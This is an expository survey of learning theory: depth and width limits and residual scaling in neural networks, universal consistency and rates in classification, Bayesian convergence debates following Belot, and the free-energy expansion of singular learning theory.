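The network of width 500 is five times as wide as the one of width 100 but much further from the infinite-width limit. Its typical signal is only about 8% of the mean, because a few random draws with very large signals pull the mean up. In *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks*, Hayou and Yang (2023) simulated 10,000 random plain networks at each of the two larger sizes. The output of a last-layer neuron was close to normally distributed at width 10,000 but had heavy tails at width 500.

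The same exponential describes how fluctuations scale in the tangent kernel, which measures how correcting the output at one input shifts the outputs at others. In *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Hanin and Nica (2019) proved that the ratio of the kernel's mean square to its squared mean is within constant factors of e^(5L/m). If L and m grow with L/m fixed, the kernel remains random, whereas the theory of infinitely wide networks treats it as a fixed number. The theorem does not specify the constants, so it does not give the size of the fluctuations in a particular network.

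Hanin and Nica also found that the first training step changes the kernel by a fraction of order (L²/(m·d))e^(5L/m), where d is the number of inputs. While L/m is small, doubling the depth roughly quadruples the change. This suggests that a deep enough network can learn features even under the scaling that makes wide, shallow networks lazy. But earlier work by Hanin showed that plain ReLU networks become numerically unstable to train unless L/m is fairly small. Hanin and Nica conjecture that, at intermediate values of L/m, such networks are stable and still learn features weakly.

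The same ratio appears in predictive coding, a proposed model of learning in the brain. Neurons first adjust their activity to reduce local prediction errors, and each connection then changes using only information from the neurons it joins. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) proves that in linear networks with skip connections (described below), this gives the same weight changes as gradient descent, up to a relative error of order L/m. The agreement therefore requires a network much wider than it is deep, and adding width doesn't guarantee it if depth grows as fast.

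### Residual networks and commuting limits

Most modern deep networks are residual, meaning that each block adds its output to its input through a skip connection. Hayou and Yang proved that the width and depth limits commute for untrained residual ReLU networks with independent normal weights if each block multiplies its output by 1/√L, where L is the depth. The distribution of a neuron's output and the similarity between the network's responses to two inputs have the same limits no matter how width and depth go to infinity. At width m and depth L, the error is at most C(1/√m + 1/√L), where C depends on the inputs but not on m or L.

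The factor 1/√L works because it makes each block's random effect small. Each block now adds about 1/(mL) to the relative variance of the signal, so L blocks add about 1/m. At width 500 and depth 500, the relative variance is of order 1/500, compared with about 144 in the plain network. The average signal grows by a factor of (1 + 1/(2L))^L, which is 1.61 at 5 layers and 1.65 in the infinite-depth limit, so even a 5-layer network is close to the limit in average growth.

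The order of limits may matter even though language models are usually much wider than they are deep. *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) argues that the errors from finite width and finite depth can shrink at different rates, so a small change in width or depth may matter.

Training makes the weights of different layers depend on each other, so it is harder to prove that the width and depth limits commute. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (Zhang and Hayou, 2026) extended the theorem to linear residual networks after any fixed number of training steps.

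Under ordinary gradient descent, the output of almost every random network approaches the same limit, but after a single step its mean square goes to infinity as depth increases. As at the regression peak, rare cases dominate the average. Clipping, a common practice that caps the size of each update, makes the mean square converge again. In experiments with five fixed ratios of width to depth, the outputs got closer to each other as the networks grew. This also happened with five nonlinear activation functions that the theorem does not cover.

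### One over depth, or one over its square root

The factor 1/√L suits random contributions, which partly cancel. Training can align the blocks' contributions so that they add up in full, and the factor then needs to be 1/L. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two factors in transformers, the networks behind language models. They tuned the settings at 2 layers and copied them to networks of up to 128 layers. The best learning rate and initial weight size stayed the same only with 1/L.

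They also trained models with about 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, and increased the data in proportion to the parameters. The table gives the loss on held-out text.

| Factor on each block | 32 layers, width 1,984 | 179 layers, width 832 |
|---|---|---|
| None (μP for width only) | 2.302 | 2.386 |
| 1/√L | 2.326 | 2.417 |
| 1/L | 2.286 | 2.330 |

Compared with μP for width only, the 1/L rule saved 11.8% of the computation at 32 layers and 34.4% at 179. With the 1/L rule, a model only 12 times as wide as it was deep came within 1% of the best loss, while μP needed a ratio of about 39. Earlier studies had favoured ratios near 100, but they may have disadvantaged deep models by giving them unsuitable settings. The table calls for similar caution because it compares copied settings and does not show how well each rule would do if engineers tuned it separately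 at every depth.

Dey and colleagues explain the result with a block that multiplies its input by two weights in turn. Training changes the block's output through each weight separately and through the product of the two changes. Under 1/√L scaling, the weight changes must shrink with depth to keep the output stable. The product then shrinks relative to the separate effects in proportion to 1/√L, or by a factor of eight between 2 and 128 layers. A deep block therefore becomes nearly linear in its weights, so settings tuned on a shallow network transfer poorly to it. Under 1/L scaling, the relative size of the product stays the same at every depth.

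This explanation applies only to blocks with at least two layers of weights. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) concludes that the 1/√L rule suits blocks with one layer, while 1/L suits those with two or more, and its tests on GPT-2-style transformers support this. Zhang and Hayou's theorem concerns blocks with a single layer of weights, so it doesn't conflict with the transformer results.

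The scaling factor also depends on how a designer adds depth. *Loop-μP* (2026) studies networks that apply one block repeatedly with the same weights. The repeated contributions align, so the factor has to be one over the number of repetitions, even where separate blocks would need one over the square root of their number. A network with a single block could be deepened either way, by repeating that block or by adding separate ones.

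Some of the evidence for 1/L does not depend on an infinite limit. Wong (2026), in *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness*, proves that with this factor, two measures of how sharply the loss can change do not depend on depth at a fixed width. With the same factor, learning rates transferred between GPT-2 models of 2 and 128 layers for two recent optimisers. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports success with several optimisers from 3 to 192 layers, but also reports that infinite-width predictions can fail at realistic widths. In *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025), the best learning rate stayed about the same under every residual scaling tested, so a stable learning rate is weak evidence for any one depth limit.

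In *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026) prove an error bound for networks that follow the 1/L rule. They distinguish the width D of the stream that runs between blocks from the width M inside each block. For a fixed number of training steps, with clipping, the error is at most a constant times 1/L + √(D/(ML)) + 1/√D. The network approaches their limit if D, M and L all grow, D/(ML) goes to zero, and M grows at least as fast as D. In experiments where D/(ML) did not go to zero, they saw a different limit.

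Meta's Llama 3 language models have M between three and four times D. If M is 3.5D, then D/(ML) is 1/(3.5L), or about 0.004 for a model with 80 layers. A ratio this small favours the limit in which the ratio goes to zero. However, the constant in the bound grows faster than exponentially with the number of training steps and examples, so the theorem can't be used to show that a fully trained model is close to that limit. Even with the best shape, halving the bound takes 64 times as many parameters.

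### Which sequence to choose

*Which infinite sequence?*, a blog post by the statistician Thomas Lumley, raises the general question. Theorems about a study with a main sample and a validation sample often assume that the ratio of their sizes approaches a constant, although a real study has only one ratio. Lumley shows that this assumption is harmless if the ratio stays within fixed bounds and affects only the spread of the estimate. The analyst can put the actual ratio into the formula for the spread, and the approximation holds even along a sequence where the ratio keeps switching between 2 and 0.5. The ratio needs more care when it carries information about the subject, as the number of babies per delivery does about how common twins are.

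The choice should also preserve whatever makes the problem difficult. In *Nine and sixty ways*, Lumley considers a clinical trial with 1,000 patients and a 90% chance of detecting a treatment that cuts a risk by 30%. If the effect stays fixed as the trial grows, detection soon becomes almost certain. With 4,000 patients, the chance of missing the effect is about three in a million. Lumley prefers a sequence in which the effect shrinks so that the chance of detection stays at 90%, because real trials are barely large enough.

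For regression, this reasoning favours keeping p/n at its actual value, because 200 samples are scarce only relative to the number of unknowns. For a plain network, it favours doing the same with L/m. But a ratio that is harmless in one design can matter in another, so one has to show which ratios affect the quantity of interest, for example with an exact formula or an error bound that covers every path.

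Simulation is often easier. For the regression with 100 unknowns, the excess error varies by about 0.2 from one data set to the next, so a hundred simulated data sets would estimate its average to within about 0.02, easily enough to distinguish 0.5 from 1.0. Nobody can afford to train the largest language models a hundred times. Engineers can train a series of smaller ones, but they still have to choose how width, depth and data grow from one model to the next, and a series that only gets wider provides little evidence about depth. Training several series with different ratios, as Zhang and Hayou did, tests whether that choice matters at affordable sizes. If the results differ, the series that keeps the large model's own ratios is the best available guide, although using it still requires extrapolating to an untested size.

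## Learners guaranteed to find the truth with unlimited data

For some learning rules, statisticians have proved that the error approaches the lowest achievable value as the amount of data grows, whatever process generates the data. Philosophers have used similar theorems about agents who reason with probabilities to argue that an agent's starting opinions hardly matter in the long run. Neither kind of theorem gives the amount of data required. For the learning rules, statisticians have also proved that nobody can give this amount without further assumptions.

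### Nearest neighbours and Stone's theorem

In classification, each example consists of an input and a label, which is 0 or 1. The learner receives n examples, drawn independently from a fixed, unknown distribution, and produces a classifier. The classifier's error is the probability that it mislabels a new example. Someone who knew the distribution could achieve the lowest possible error, called the Bayes error, by always choosing the more probable label for each input. If every input has the label 1 with probability 0.9, the Bayes error is 0.1.

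The k-nearest-neighbour rule labels a new input by a majority vote among the k closest inputs in the sample. With k = 1, it copies a single noisy label, which in this example differs from the new input's label with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18, however large the sample is. A larger k averages out the noise but includes more distant inputs. In 1977 Charles Stone proved that the expected error tends to the Bayes error for every distribution if k goes to infinity while k/n goes to zero. A rule with this property is called universally consistent, and Stone's proof was the first to show that such rules exist.

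Consistent rules can handle even distributions where inputs with different labels lie arbitrarily close together. Suppose half the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the other half are fractions from a fixed list, where the first fraction comes up half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on. The label records whether the input is a fraction. Although there are fractions arbitrarily close to every number, the nearest-neighbour rule with k = 1 has an error of about 1% after 1,000 examples. The error is low because the common fractions recur exactly, and only about ten different fractions turn up among about 500 random numbers.

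### A bad distribution for every rule

For any learning rule and any sample size, there is a distribution for which the sample is far too small. Suppose there are K equally likely inputs, and a coin toss fixes the label of each. The learner can only guess the labels of inputs it has not seen, so after n examples its error, averaged over the coin tosses, is at least ½(1 − 1/K)ⁿ. With a million examples and 100 million inputs, this bound is 0.495. The Bayes error is zero, because each input's label never changes.

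This bound allows the bad distribution to change with the sample size. If K stays at 100 million, the bound falls to about 0.00002 after a billion examples. Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, proved a stronger result in which the distribution stays fixed. For any rule and any sequence of positive numbers that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution for which the rule's error exceeds the Bayes error by more than the sequence's nth term at infinitely many sample sizes n. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *Slow Rates of Convergence*, give a version that applies at every sample size, provided the sequence never increases and starts at 1/16 or below.

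A distribution of this kind needs infinitely many inputs, with a lot of probability on rare ones. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers, and the probability of drawing one above m is 1/(1 + log₁₀ m). A billion examples include at most a billion different numbers, so about a tenth of the probability, or more, remains on numbers the learner has never seen. If each number's label was fixed in advance by a coin toss, the average error is still at least about 5%. Reducing this bound to 2.5% takes 10¹⁹ examples. The error of a learner that memorises labels still tends to zero, because the learner eventually sees every number that can occur.

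Stone's and Devroye's theorems are compatible because the order of choices differs between them. In the table, each choice may depend only on earlier ones.

| Claim | Order of choices | True or false |
|---|---|---|
| For every distribution, the error eventually comes within any tolerance of the Bayes error | rule, distribution, tolerance, sample size | True, by Stone's theorem |
| One sample size is enough for all distributions | rule, tolerance, sample size, distribution | False, by the example with K inputs |
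| One rate holds for all distributions, apart from a constant | rule, rate, distribution, constant | False, by Devroye's theorem |

The last claim fails even though the constant may depend on the distribution. For a proposed rate R(n), we can apply Devroye's theorem to the sequence √R(n), which exceeds C × R(n) for any constant C once R(n) is small enough. So there is a distribution for which no constant makes the rate hold.

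By Hoeffding's inequality, a test on 10,000 fresh examples measures a classifier's current error to within 0.014 in at least 95% of cases, whatever the distribution. The Bayes error is harder to estimate. Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, proved that no method has a guaranteed rate of convergence either. So a measured error of 5% could be unavoidable noise, or more data could slowly remove it.

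A guaranteed rate therefore requires assumptions about the distribution. Assumptions about the inputs alone are not enough, because the difficulty can lie entirely in the labels. In *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014) derive distribution-dependent finite-sample bounds for nearest neighbours. These bounds show which features of a problem make it easy, but a user who doesn't know the distribution can't use them to calculate the required sample size.

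### Uniform and universal rates

A common assumption is that the correct labels follow some rule in a known set, called a concept class. The standard theory, PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, looks for a bound on the error that holds for every distribution consistent with the class. Whether such a bound exists depends on the class's VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of labels. If the VC dimension is a finite number d, the best worst-case error after n examples is of order d/n, but if it is infinite, there is no uniform guarantee.

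Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, object that the worst distribution in this theory can change with the sample size. In practice, the source of the data usually stays the same while the learner collects more, and in experiments around 1990, error fell much faster than the uniform bound. They therefore fix the distribution first and ask how fast the error shrinks, allowing the constants to depend on the distribution. For noise-free labels, they prove that the optimal rate for every class with at least three concepts is either exponential, 1/n, or arbitrarily slow, where n is the sample size.

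Thresholds on the whole numbers show how far the uniform and universal rates can differ. Each concept labels a number 1 if the number is at least t and 0 otherwise, and the learner has to find t. Suppose the learner takes the smallest number it has seen labelled 1 as its guess for t. It makes no further errors once it has seen the smallest number that occurs with the label 1. If that number has probability p, the chance of missing it in n examples is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially with n. If only two numbers occur, both labelled 1, and the smaller has probability p, the expected error is p(1 − p)ⁿ.

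| Examples | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | Worst p for this sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.0090 | 0.00099 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.0000027 | 0.0037 | 0.00090 | 0.0037 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 0.0000004 | 0.00037 | 0.00037 |

In each column with a fixed p, the error eventually falls exponentially, but in the last column it falls only as 0.37/n, because the worst p is always close to 1/n. No rule can avoid this, because the label of the smaller number could be 0 or 1, depending on t, and a learner that has not seen the number has to guess. When p is 1/n, every rule has an error of at least about 0.18/n, averaged over the two possible labels. The class therefore has an exponential rate for each distribution but no uniform exponential bound.

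An exponential rate may also not be noticeable at the sample sizes someone has. With p = 0.001, the error falls by less than a tenth between 10 and 100 examples. For this class, the uniform theory still bounds the error at these sample sizes. The rule mislabels a new number only if that number has the label 1 and is smaller than every number labeled 1 in the sample. Among n + 1 independent draws, the chance that the last is the smallest number labeled 1 is at most 1/(n + 1), whatever the distribution.

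Other classes have an exponential rate but no uniform guarantee. Bousquet and colleagues describe one in which the inputs are divided into separate groups of size 1, 2, 3 and so on. A concept can label any members of one group 1, but must label everything else 0. A single example with the label 1 reveals the group, and only finitely many possibilities remain, so for each distribution the error falls exponentially. But for any sample size, there is a group so large that the learner has seen almost none of it, and the learner's error can be close to one half. Le Cam's complaint about limit theorems applies here, since the exponential rate puts no useful limit on the error at any particular n.

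Bousquet and colleagues find the rate of a class by analysing a game. An adversary names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary announces the opposite label. The game continues as long as some concept agrees with every label announced so far. A class has an exponential rate exactly when the adversary cannot keep the game going for ever. For thresholds on the whole numbers, the learner can start by predicting 0. If the adversary names 1,024 and announces 1, only 1,024 thresholds remain possible, and a learner that always predicts the more common label among them will make at most ten more mistakes. The adversary could have started with a larger number, so the number of mistakes has no fixed bound, but every game ends. On the real line, the adversary can keep halving the interval of possible thresholds for ever, and the optimal rate is 1/n. A class requires arbitrarily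 slow rates if the adversary can also keep going for ever in a harder game, in which turn k involves k inputs and every combination of their labels has to remain possible.

### Noise and other extensions

The original theorem assumed noise-free labels. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) removes this assumption by measuring how far the learner's error exceeds that of the best concept in the class. The same two games still determine the rates, but the rates are different.

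| Class | Uniform rate without noise | Universal rate without noise | Universal rate with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more concepts, but finitely many | 1/n | exponential | exponential |
| Thresholds on the whole numbers | 1/n | exponential | as close to exponential as one likes |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1/n | 1/n | faster than 1/√n, by no fixed margin |
| One active group among groups of every size | none | exponential | as close to exponential as one likes |
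| All functions on an infinite set of inputs | none | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

For thresholds on the real line with noise, √n times the excess error goes to zero for every distribution. But no specific rate faster than 1/√n holds for every distribution. The uniform rate is 1/√n.

The choice of learning rule matters more in this theory than in the uniform one. When the VC dimension is finite and labels are noise-free, any rule that picks a concept consistent with the data achieves nearly the best uniform rate. Bousquet and colleagues give an example where an exponential universal rate is possible but some rules that fit the data learn arbitrarily slowly. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) found four possible rates for such rules without noise. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) found three with noise, and showed that only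 finite classes have an exponential rate. For thresholds on the whole numbers, fitting noisy data as well as possible guarantees only that the error shrinks faster than 1/√n, whereas a specially designed rule can achieve a nearly exponential rate.

*Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) proves that the three rates also apply to problems with more than two labels, as long as the number of labels is bounded. But when the learner predicts a number and the error is the average distance from the correct value, infinitely many rates are possible. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with $Q$-Aggregation* (2026) mentions this earlier result and takes up the more practical question of whether universal and uniform rates are compatible when a problem allows both. A learner with both kinds of guarantee would be protected at small sample sizes and still benefit from an easy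 distribution at larger ones.

### Reichenbach's defence of induction

Hans Reichenbach used convergence in the 1930s to answer David Hume's question of why anyone should expect the future to resemble the past. His rule is to estimate the long-run frequency of an outcome in an endless series of observations by its frequency so far. If the frequency has a limit, the estimate eventually comes within any tolerance of it and stays there. No rule can find a limit that doesn't exist, so Reichenbach's rule succeeds if any rule can. He concluded that we have nothing to lose by following it.

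The same argument supports many other rules. A rule that gives 0.9 for the first billion observations and the observed frequency afterwards converges whenever Reichenbach's does. Any behaviour over a finite period is compatible with convergence, as with Geyer's estimator that returns 42. Reichenbach knew of these alternatives and preferred his own rule because it was simpler, but the convergence argument gives no reason to expect a simpler rule to be more accurate in the short run.

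Reichenbach assumed even less than Stone, only that a limiting frequency exists. Under that assumption, a billion heads in a row are consistent with any limiting frequency. If the draws are also independent and come from an unchanging distribution, the error bound for coin tosses applies, so the first billion observations are very informative. But a sceptic about induction has no reason to grant these extra conditions, since they already assume that the future resembles the past in an important way.

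### Convergence as a defence of subjective priors

Bayesians represent beliefs as probabilities. An agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each hypothesis, and updates these probabilities by conditioning on evidence as it arrives. Subjective Bayesians allow almost any prior, so critics object that two rational people could draw opposite conclusions from the same data. The standard reply is that with enough shared evidence, both will converge on the truth.

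Leonard Savage gave a version of this reply in 1954. Suppose a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two thirds, and each tail halves them. If two thirds is correct, 99 tosses typically give about 66 heads and 33 tails, which multiplies the odds by 2³³, or about 8.6 billion. Someone who started at a million to one against the truth now favours it by about 8,600 to one, and someone who started at a million to one in favour is even more certain. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues explain that Savage understood objectivity as this kind of agreement within a well-defined community of investigators.

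Later theorems cover far more cases. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under mild conditions, an agent gives probability zero to the set of hypotheses on which her beliefs would fail to converge to the truth. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two agents who agree about which events have probability zero are each certain that their forecasts of the whole future will become almost identical.

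In his 1992 book *Bayes or Bust?*, John Earman objected that such results don't show how soon the agreement will come. Even Savage's coin raises this problem. For any number of tosses n, someone who starts at more than 2ⁿ to one against the truth will still reject it after n heads in a row. This person has not ruled anything out and will eventually converge. The argument from convergence therefore works for a community whose prior odds lie within known limits, since each extra factor of a thousand takes only about 30 more tosses to overcome. It doesn't work for everyone whom subjective Bayesians count as rational. (Some Bayesian predictors, including Ray Solomonoff's, have explicit error bounds, but these also depend on the prior probability of the truth.)

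Clark Glymour made a different objection in 1980. The theorems describe what an agent expects to happen under her own prior, which can differ from what will happen. Suppose an agent is certain that a coin lands heads one third of the time, but the coin is fair. She will never learn that it is fair, yet Doob's theorem still holds for her because she gives that possibility probability zero.

A prior that gives some probability to every small region of hypotheses can still fail to lead to the truth. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) describes results that David Freedman proved in the 1960s for a process such as a roulette wheel, where the chance of each outcome is unknown. Any such prior will lead to the truth if there are finitely many outcomes, but if there are infinitely many, it can make an agent increasingly sure of a particular false hypothesis. Some priors always work in the infinite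 case, but they are rare in a mathematical sense.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot's own argument concerns a sequence of 0s and 1s that an agent sees one digit at a time. She has to judge whether the whole sequence has some property that no finite part can settle, such as containing only finitely many 1s. To succeed by Belot's standard, she only has to reach a point after which she always gives the correct answer a probability above one half.

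Suppose she gives probability one half to the digits being fair coin tosses, which would produce infinitely many 1s. She divides the other half among all the sequences with finitely many 1s, giving 90% of it to the sequence of all 0s, 9% to the next on her list, 0.9% to the one after that, and so on. If the first ten digits are 0, her probability for "finitely many" rises above 0.998. Suppose each further digit then rules out the most probable remaining sequence on her list. Each such digit removes at least nine tenths of the probability on the list, but only half of the probability on the coin hypothesis. After five of them, her probability for "finitely many" is below 0.25. A long enough run of 0s will raise it again, and it can keep rising and falling like this for ever.

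The sequences that keep the agent changing her mind forever are typical in a topological sense. We can explain this sense with a game in which two players take turns adding a block of digits of any finite length to a sequence. A set of sequences is negligible if the second player can always keep the final sequence out of it. Here, the second player can always add digits that push the agent's probability above one half and then below it, so the sequences on which she eventually stops changing her mind are negligible. But she assigns probability zero to the set of sequences that keep her changing her mind forever.

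Belot concedes that other methods do no better on this problem. He objects that only the Bayesian has to be certain of success. Someone might favor a prior but think there is some chance that it won't lead them to the truth, which is incoherent by Bayesian standards.

Belot argues that Bayesians can't solve this problem by requiring rational priors to be harder to confuse. Some finite amount of evidence would then have to settle the question irreversibly, which he finds implausible for real problems, such as judging from a stream of observations whether a physical system that is probably chaotic is in fact periodic. He also shows that the requirement would not be enough, using the example of an agent who forecasts snow each day. She gives probability zero to a lasting mismatch between her forecasts and how often it snows. But if it snows exactly when she gives snow a probability below one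 half, the mismatch never goes away, and sequences that produce a lasting mismatch are again topologically typical.

### Replies to Belot

Cisewski and colleagues reject topology as a standard for beliefs, and the game supports their view. After m digits, the second player can add 9m heads and then 90m tails, which takes the share of heads to at least 90% and then down to at most 10%. A topologically typical sequence therefore has no limiting frequency of heads, although a fair coin produces a limiting frequency of one half with probability one. An agent who gave high probability to everything topologically typical would have to expect that the share of heads in coin tosses never settles. Topological typicality describes what a hostile opponent with full knowledge of the agent's prior could arrange, and data rarely arise that way.

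Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, think this misses Belot's point. On their reading, he doesn't require anyone to give typical sets a high probability. He objects only that Bayesianism forbids an agent from giving a typical set any probability when the agent would fail on it. This is a better argument, because it needs topology only to show that the failures are not atypical.

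In *Bayesian Humility*, Elga (2016) replies that the certainty comes from an optional assumption. The theorem that Belot uses depends on countable additivity. Under this rule, the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Some Bayesians accept the rule only for finite lists, and they are free to doubt that they will converge on the truth. Savage's original theorem does not need countable additivity, so convergence in the simplest case still holds for these Bayesians.

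Without countable additivity, a learner can give positive probability to becoming certain of something false. Suppose a friend picks a whole number, either by counting coin tosses up to the first head or by a method that favours no number over another, and you consider the two methods equally likely. The second method has to give each number probability zero, which countable additivity forbids because the total would then be zero. If your friend tells you that the number is 7, you become certain that they used the first method, because 7 had a chance of 1/128 under the first and zero under the second. The same would happen with any other number, so before hearing it you give probability one half to becoming certain of something false. Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, show that the supposedly modest beliefs proposed by Elga and by Nielsen and Stewart also allow convergence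 to certainty in a falsehood, and deny that this is modesty.

Huttegger (2022), in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, notes that agents who use ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers also avoid the theorem's conclusion. He himself proposes representing the long run differently, using Edward Nelson's elementary version of probability theory. In this theory, a long run has a finite number of steps, though that number is larger than any ordinary number. Huttegger argues that the convergence theorems then lead to a suitably modest Bayesianism. His proposal is attractive because the questions in Belot's examples are about a completed infinite sequence, which no agent ever observes.

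Whether the objection applies also depends on the question the agent is trying to answer. *Pride and Probability* proves that convergence to the truth is topologically typical for several natural classes of problem, but atypical for some problems in every sufficiently complex class. Belot's examples are therefore not isolated, but his argument does not threaten Bayesian learning in general.

### What convergence can justify

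In *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996), Kevin Kelly, who developed much of formal learning theory, asks whether a method finds the truth in every case that the background assumptions allow, including cases with probability zero. By this standard, no method can decide whether a sequence contains finitely many 1s, but a method can achieve a weaker goal by answering "finitely many" whenever the latest digit is 0 and "infinitely many" whenever it is 1. This method settles permanently on "finitely many" exactly when that answer is true, although it may never settle when that answer is false.

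For Kelly, then, convergence is a minimum requirement. Failing to converge is a good objection to a method if another method would converge, but converging does not make a method's current answer trustworthy. This view accepts the criticism of Reichenbach, but convergence is still useful because it separates problems that more data can solve from those it cannot.

In later work Kelly tried to derive advice for the short run by counting changes of mind. Suppose the question is whether a 1 will ever appear. A method that answers "no" until it sees a 1 changes its answer at most once. If a method starts with "yes" and sees only 0s, it must eventually switch to "no", or it would stay wrong forever if no 1 came. A 1 could then appear and force a second change. Both methods converge, but the first needs fewer changes in the worst case, which is a reason to prefer it from the first digit. However,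 the argument doesn't limit when the changes happen, so the first method's one change could come after ten digits or after ten billion.

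## Large-sample formulas in singular learning theory

Bayesian convergence theorems guarantee that, under suitable conditions, a learner will eventually find the truth, but they don't describe what it believes before then. Singular learning theory (SLT), developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, addresses this with a formula that estimates how strongly a Bayesian learner prefers one region of a network's weights to another after n examples. The formula becomes exact in a certain sense as n grows while the network stays the same. Researchers disagree about whether it is informative about networks with more weights than examples.

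### Why networks break the classical assumptions

Classical large-sample statistics assumes that one parameter setting fits best and that the log likelihood is nearly quadratic around it, as in Geyer's derivation. The log likelihood must curve downward in every direction from that point, so that any small change in the parameters makes the fit worse.

Neural networks violate this because many weight settings compute the same function. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight b and then by a weight a. Doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged, so the curvature along that path is zero. If a neuron's output weight is zero, its input weights can take any value without affecting the output. More data does not narrow the posterior along such directions. A model is singular if it has settings where some direction has no curvature, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023)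 notes that most models in machine learning are singular.

### The free-energy expansion

Let L_n(w) be the average loss of a network with weights w on n examples, where the loss on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer. Let φ(w) be the prior. The free energy of a region W of weights is

F = −log ∫_W φ(w) e^(−nL_n(w)) dw.

The region's posterior probability is proportional to e^(−F), so a region whose free energy is lower by 1 is 2.7 times as probable. Watanabe's expansion is

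F = nL_n(w\*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + R_n.

Here w\* is the best setting in the region, λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The remainder R_n stays bounded in probability as n grows.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) defines the learning coefficient λ through V(c), the volume of weights near the best setting whose loss is within c of the minimum. As c shrinks, V(c) shrinks roughly as c^λ. For the bowl-shaped loss u² + v², the volume is proportional to c, so λ is 1. For the valley-shaped loss u², which doesn't depend on v, λ is ½. The loss u²v² has two valleys that cross. Its λ is also ½, but the crossing multiplies the volume by a factor of log(1/c), so m is 2.

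In a classical model with d parameters, λ is d/2 and m is 1. The second term is then (d/2) log n, which is the complexity penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between models. In a singular model with d parameters, λ can be much smaller than d/2.

### Two solutions compared

Suppose a network has two regions of good weights. The simpler region has a loss 0.001 higher and a learning coefficient 10 lower, and the multiplicities are equal.

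| Examples | Cost of the simpler solution's extra loss | Saving from its lower λ | Preferred if the remainders are equal | Preferred if the accurate solution's remainder is 50 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 92 | simpler, by 82 | simpler, by 132 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 115 | simpler, by 15 | simpler, by 65 |
| 130,000 | 130 | 118 | accurate, by 12 | simpler, by 38 |
| 200,000 | 200 | 122 | accurate, by 78 | accurate, by 28 |

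With equal remainders, the preference switches abruptly near n = 117,000. The odds are nearly four million to one for the simpler solution at 100,000 examples, and about 200,000 to one for the accurate one at 130,000. If the remainders differ by 50 against the accurate solution, the switch moves to about 170,000. If they differ by 50 in its favour, it moves to about 60,000.

The formula therefore identifies the preferred solution at some finite n but not others. The accurate solution is eventually preferred, and at a million examples its advantage of 862 is too large for a remainder of 50 to reverse. Between 60,000 and 170,000 examples, λ and the loss are not enough to identify the preferred solution. More data also won't make the remainder negligible beside the complexity term at any realistic n, because that term grows only logarithmically: 10 log n doesn't reach ten times a remainder of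 50 until about 5 × 10²¹ examples.

The sample adds some uncertainty, because the first term uses the loss on the n examples in it. If the accurate solution is exactly true, the difference between the two loss terms typically varies by about 15 from one sample of 117,000 examples to another, which moves the switch by about 17,000 examples in either direction.

### The exchange of April 2026

The argument over the remainder came up in April 2026 in the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. A critic, apparently Kaarel Hänni, objected that SLT studies the limit of infinite data, the opposite of having more weights than data. To the critic, this seemed a bizarre setting for studying generalisation, which is about guessing correctly from only a little data.

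The reply, apparently from Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who applies SLT to deep learning, was that this misdescribes the theory. SLT uses the average loss over all possible data, but most of statistics uses such averages too without being called a theory of infinity. Most of SLT's difficult mathematics concerns the gap between that average and the loss on a finite sample. The terms neglected in the expansion could in principle outweigh the leading ones at any given n, but the same is true of similar expansions throughout applied mathematics and physics, which are highly successful. On this view, only experiments can show where such expansions hold.

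The critic agreed that it would be strange to rule out the formula at finite n on principle. The narrower disagreement was over whether, when two functions fit the data equally well, the difference in their posterior probabilities comes mostly from the terms that SLT keeps. The critic guessed that in most reasonable cases networks already generalise at a smaller n than is needed for those terms to dominate. The critic was confident of this for infinitely wide networks but much less so for reasonable cases in general, and invited the other side to register opposite guesses. The critic added that the question can also be tested without experiments, by estimating the neglected terms or solving some cases exactly.

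Some cases can be solved exactly. For the crossed-valley function u²v², with a uniform prior on the square from −1 to 1, the remainder is 0.46 at n = 100 and 0.68 at n = 1,000,000, and it tends to 0.81. The expansion is therefore useful here at ordinary sample sizes.

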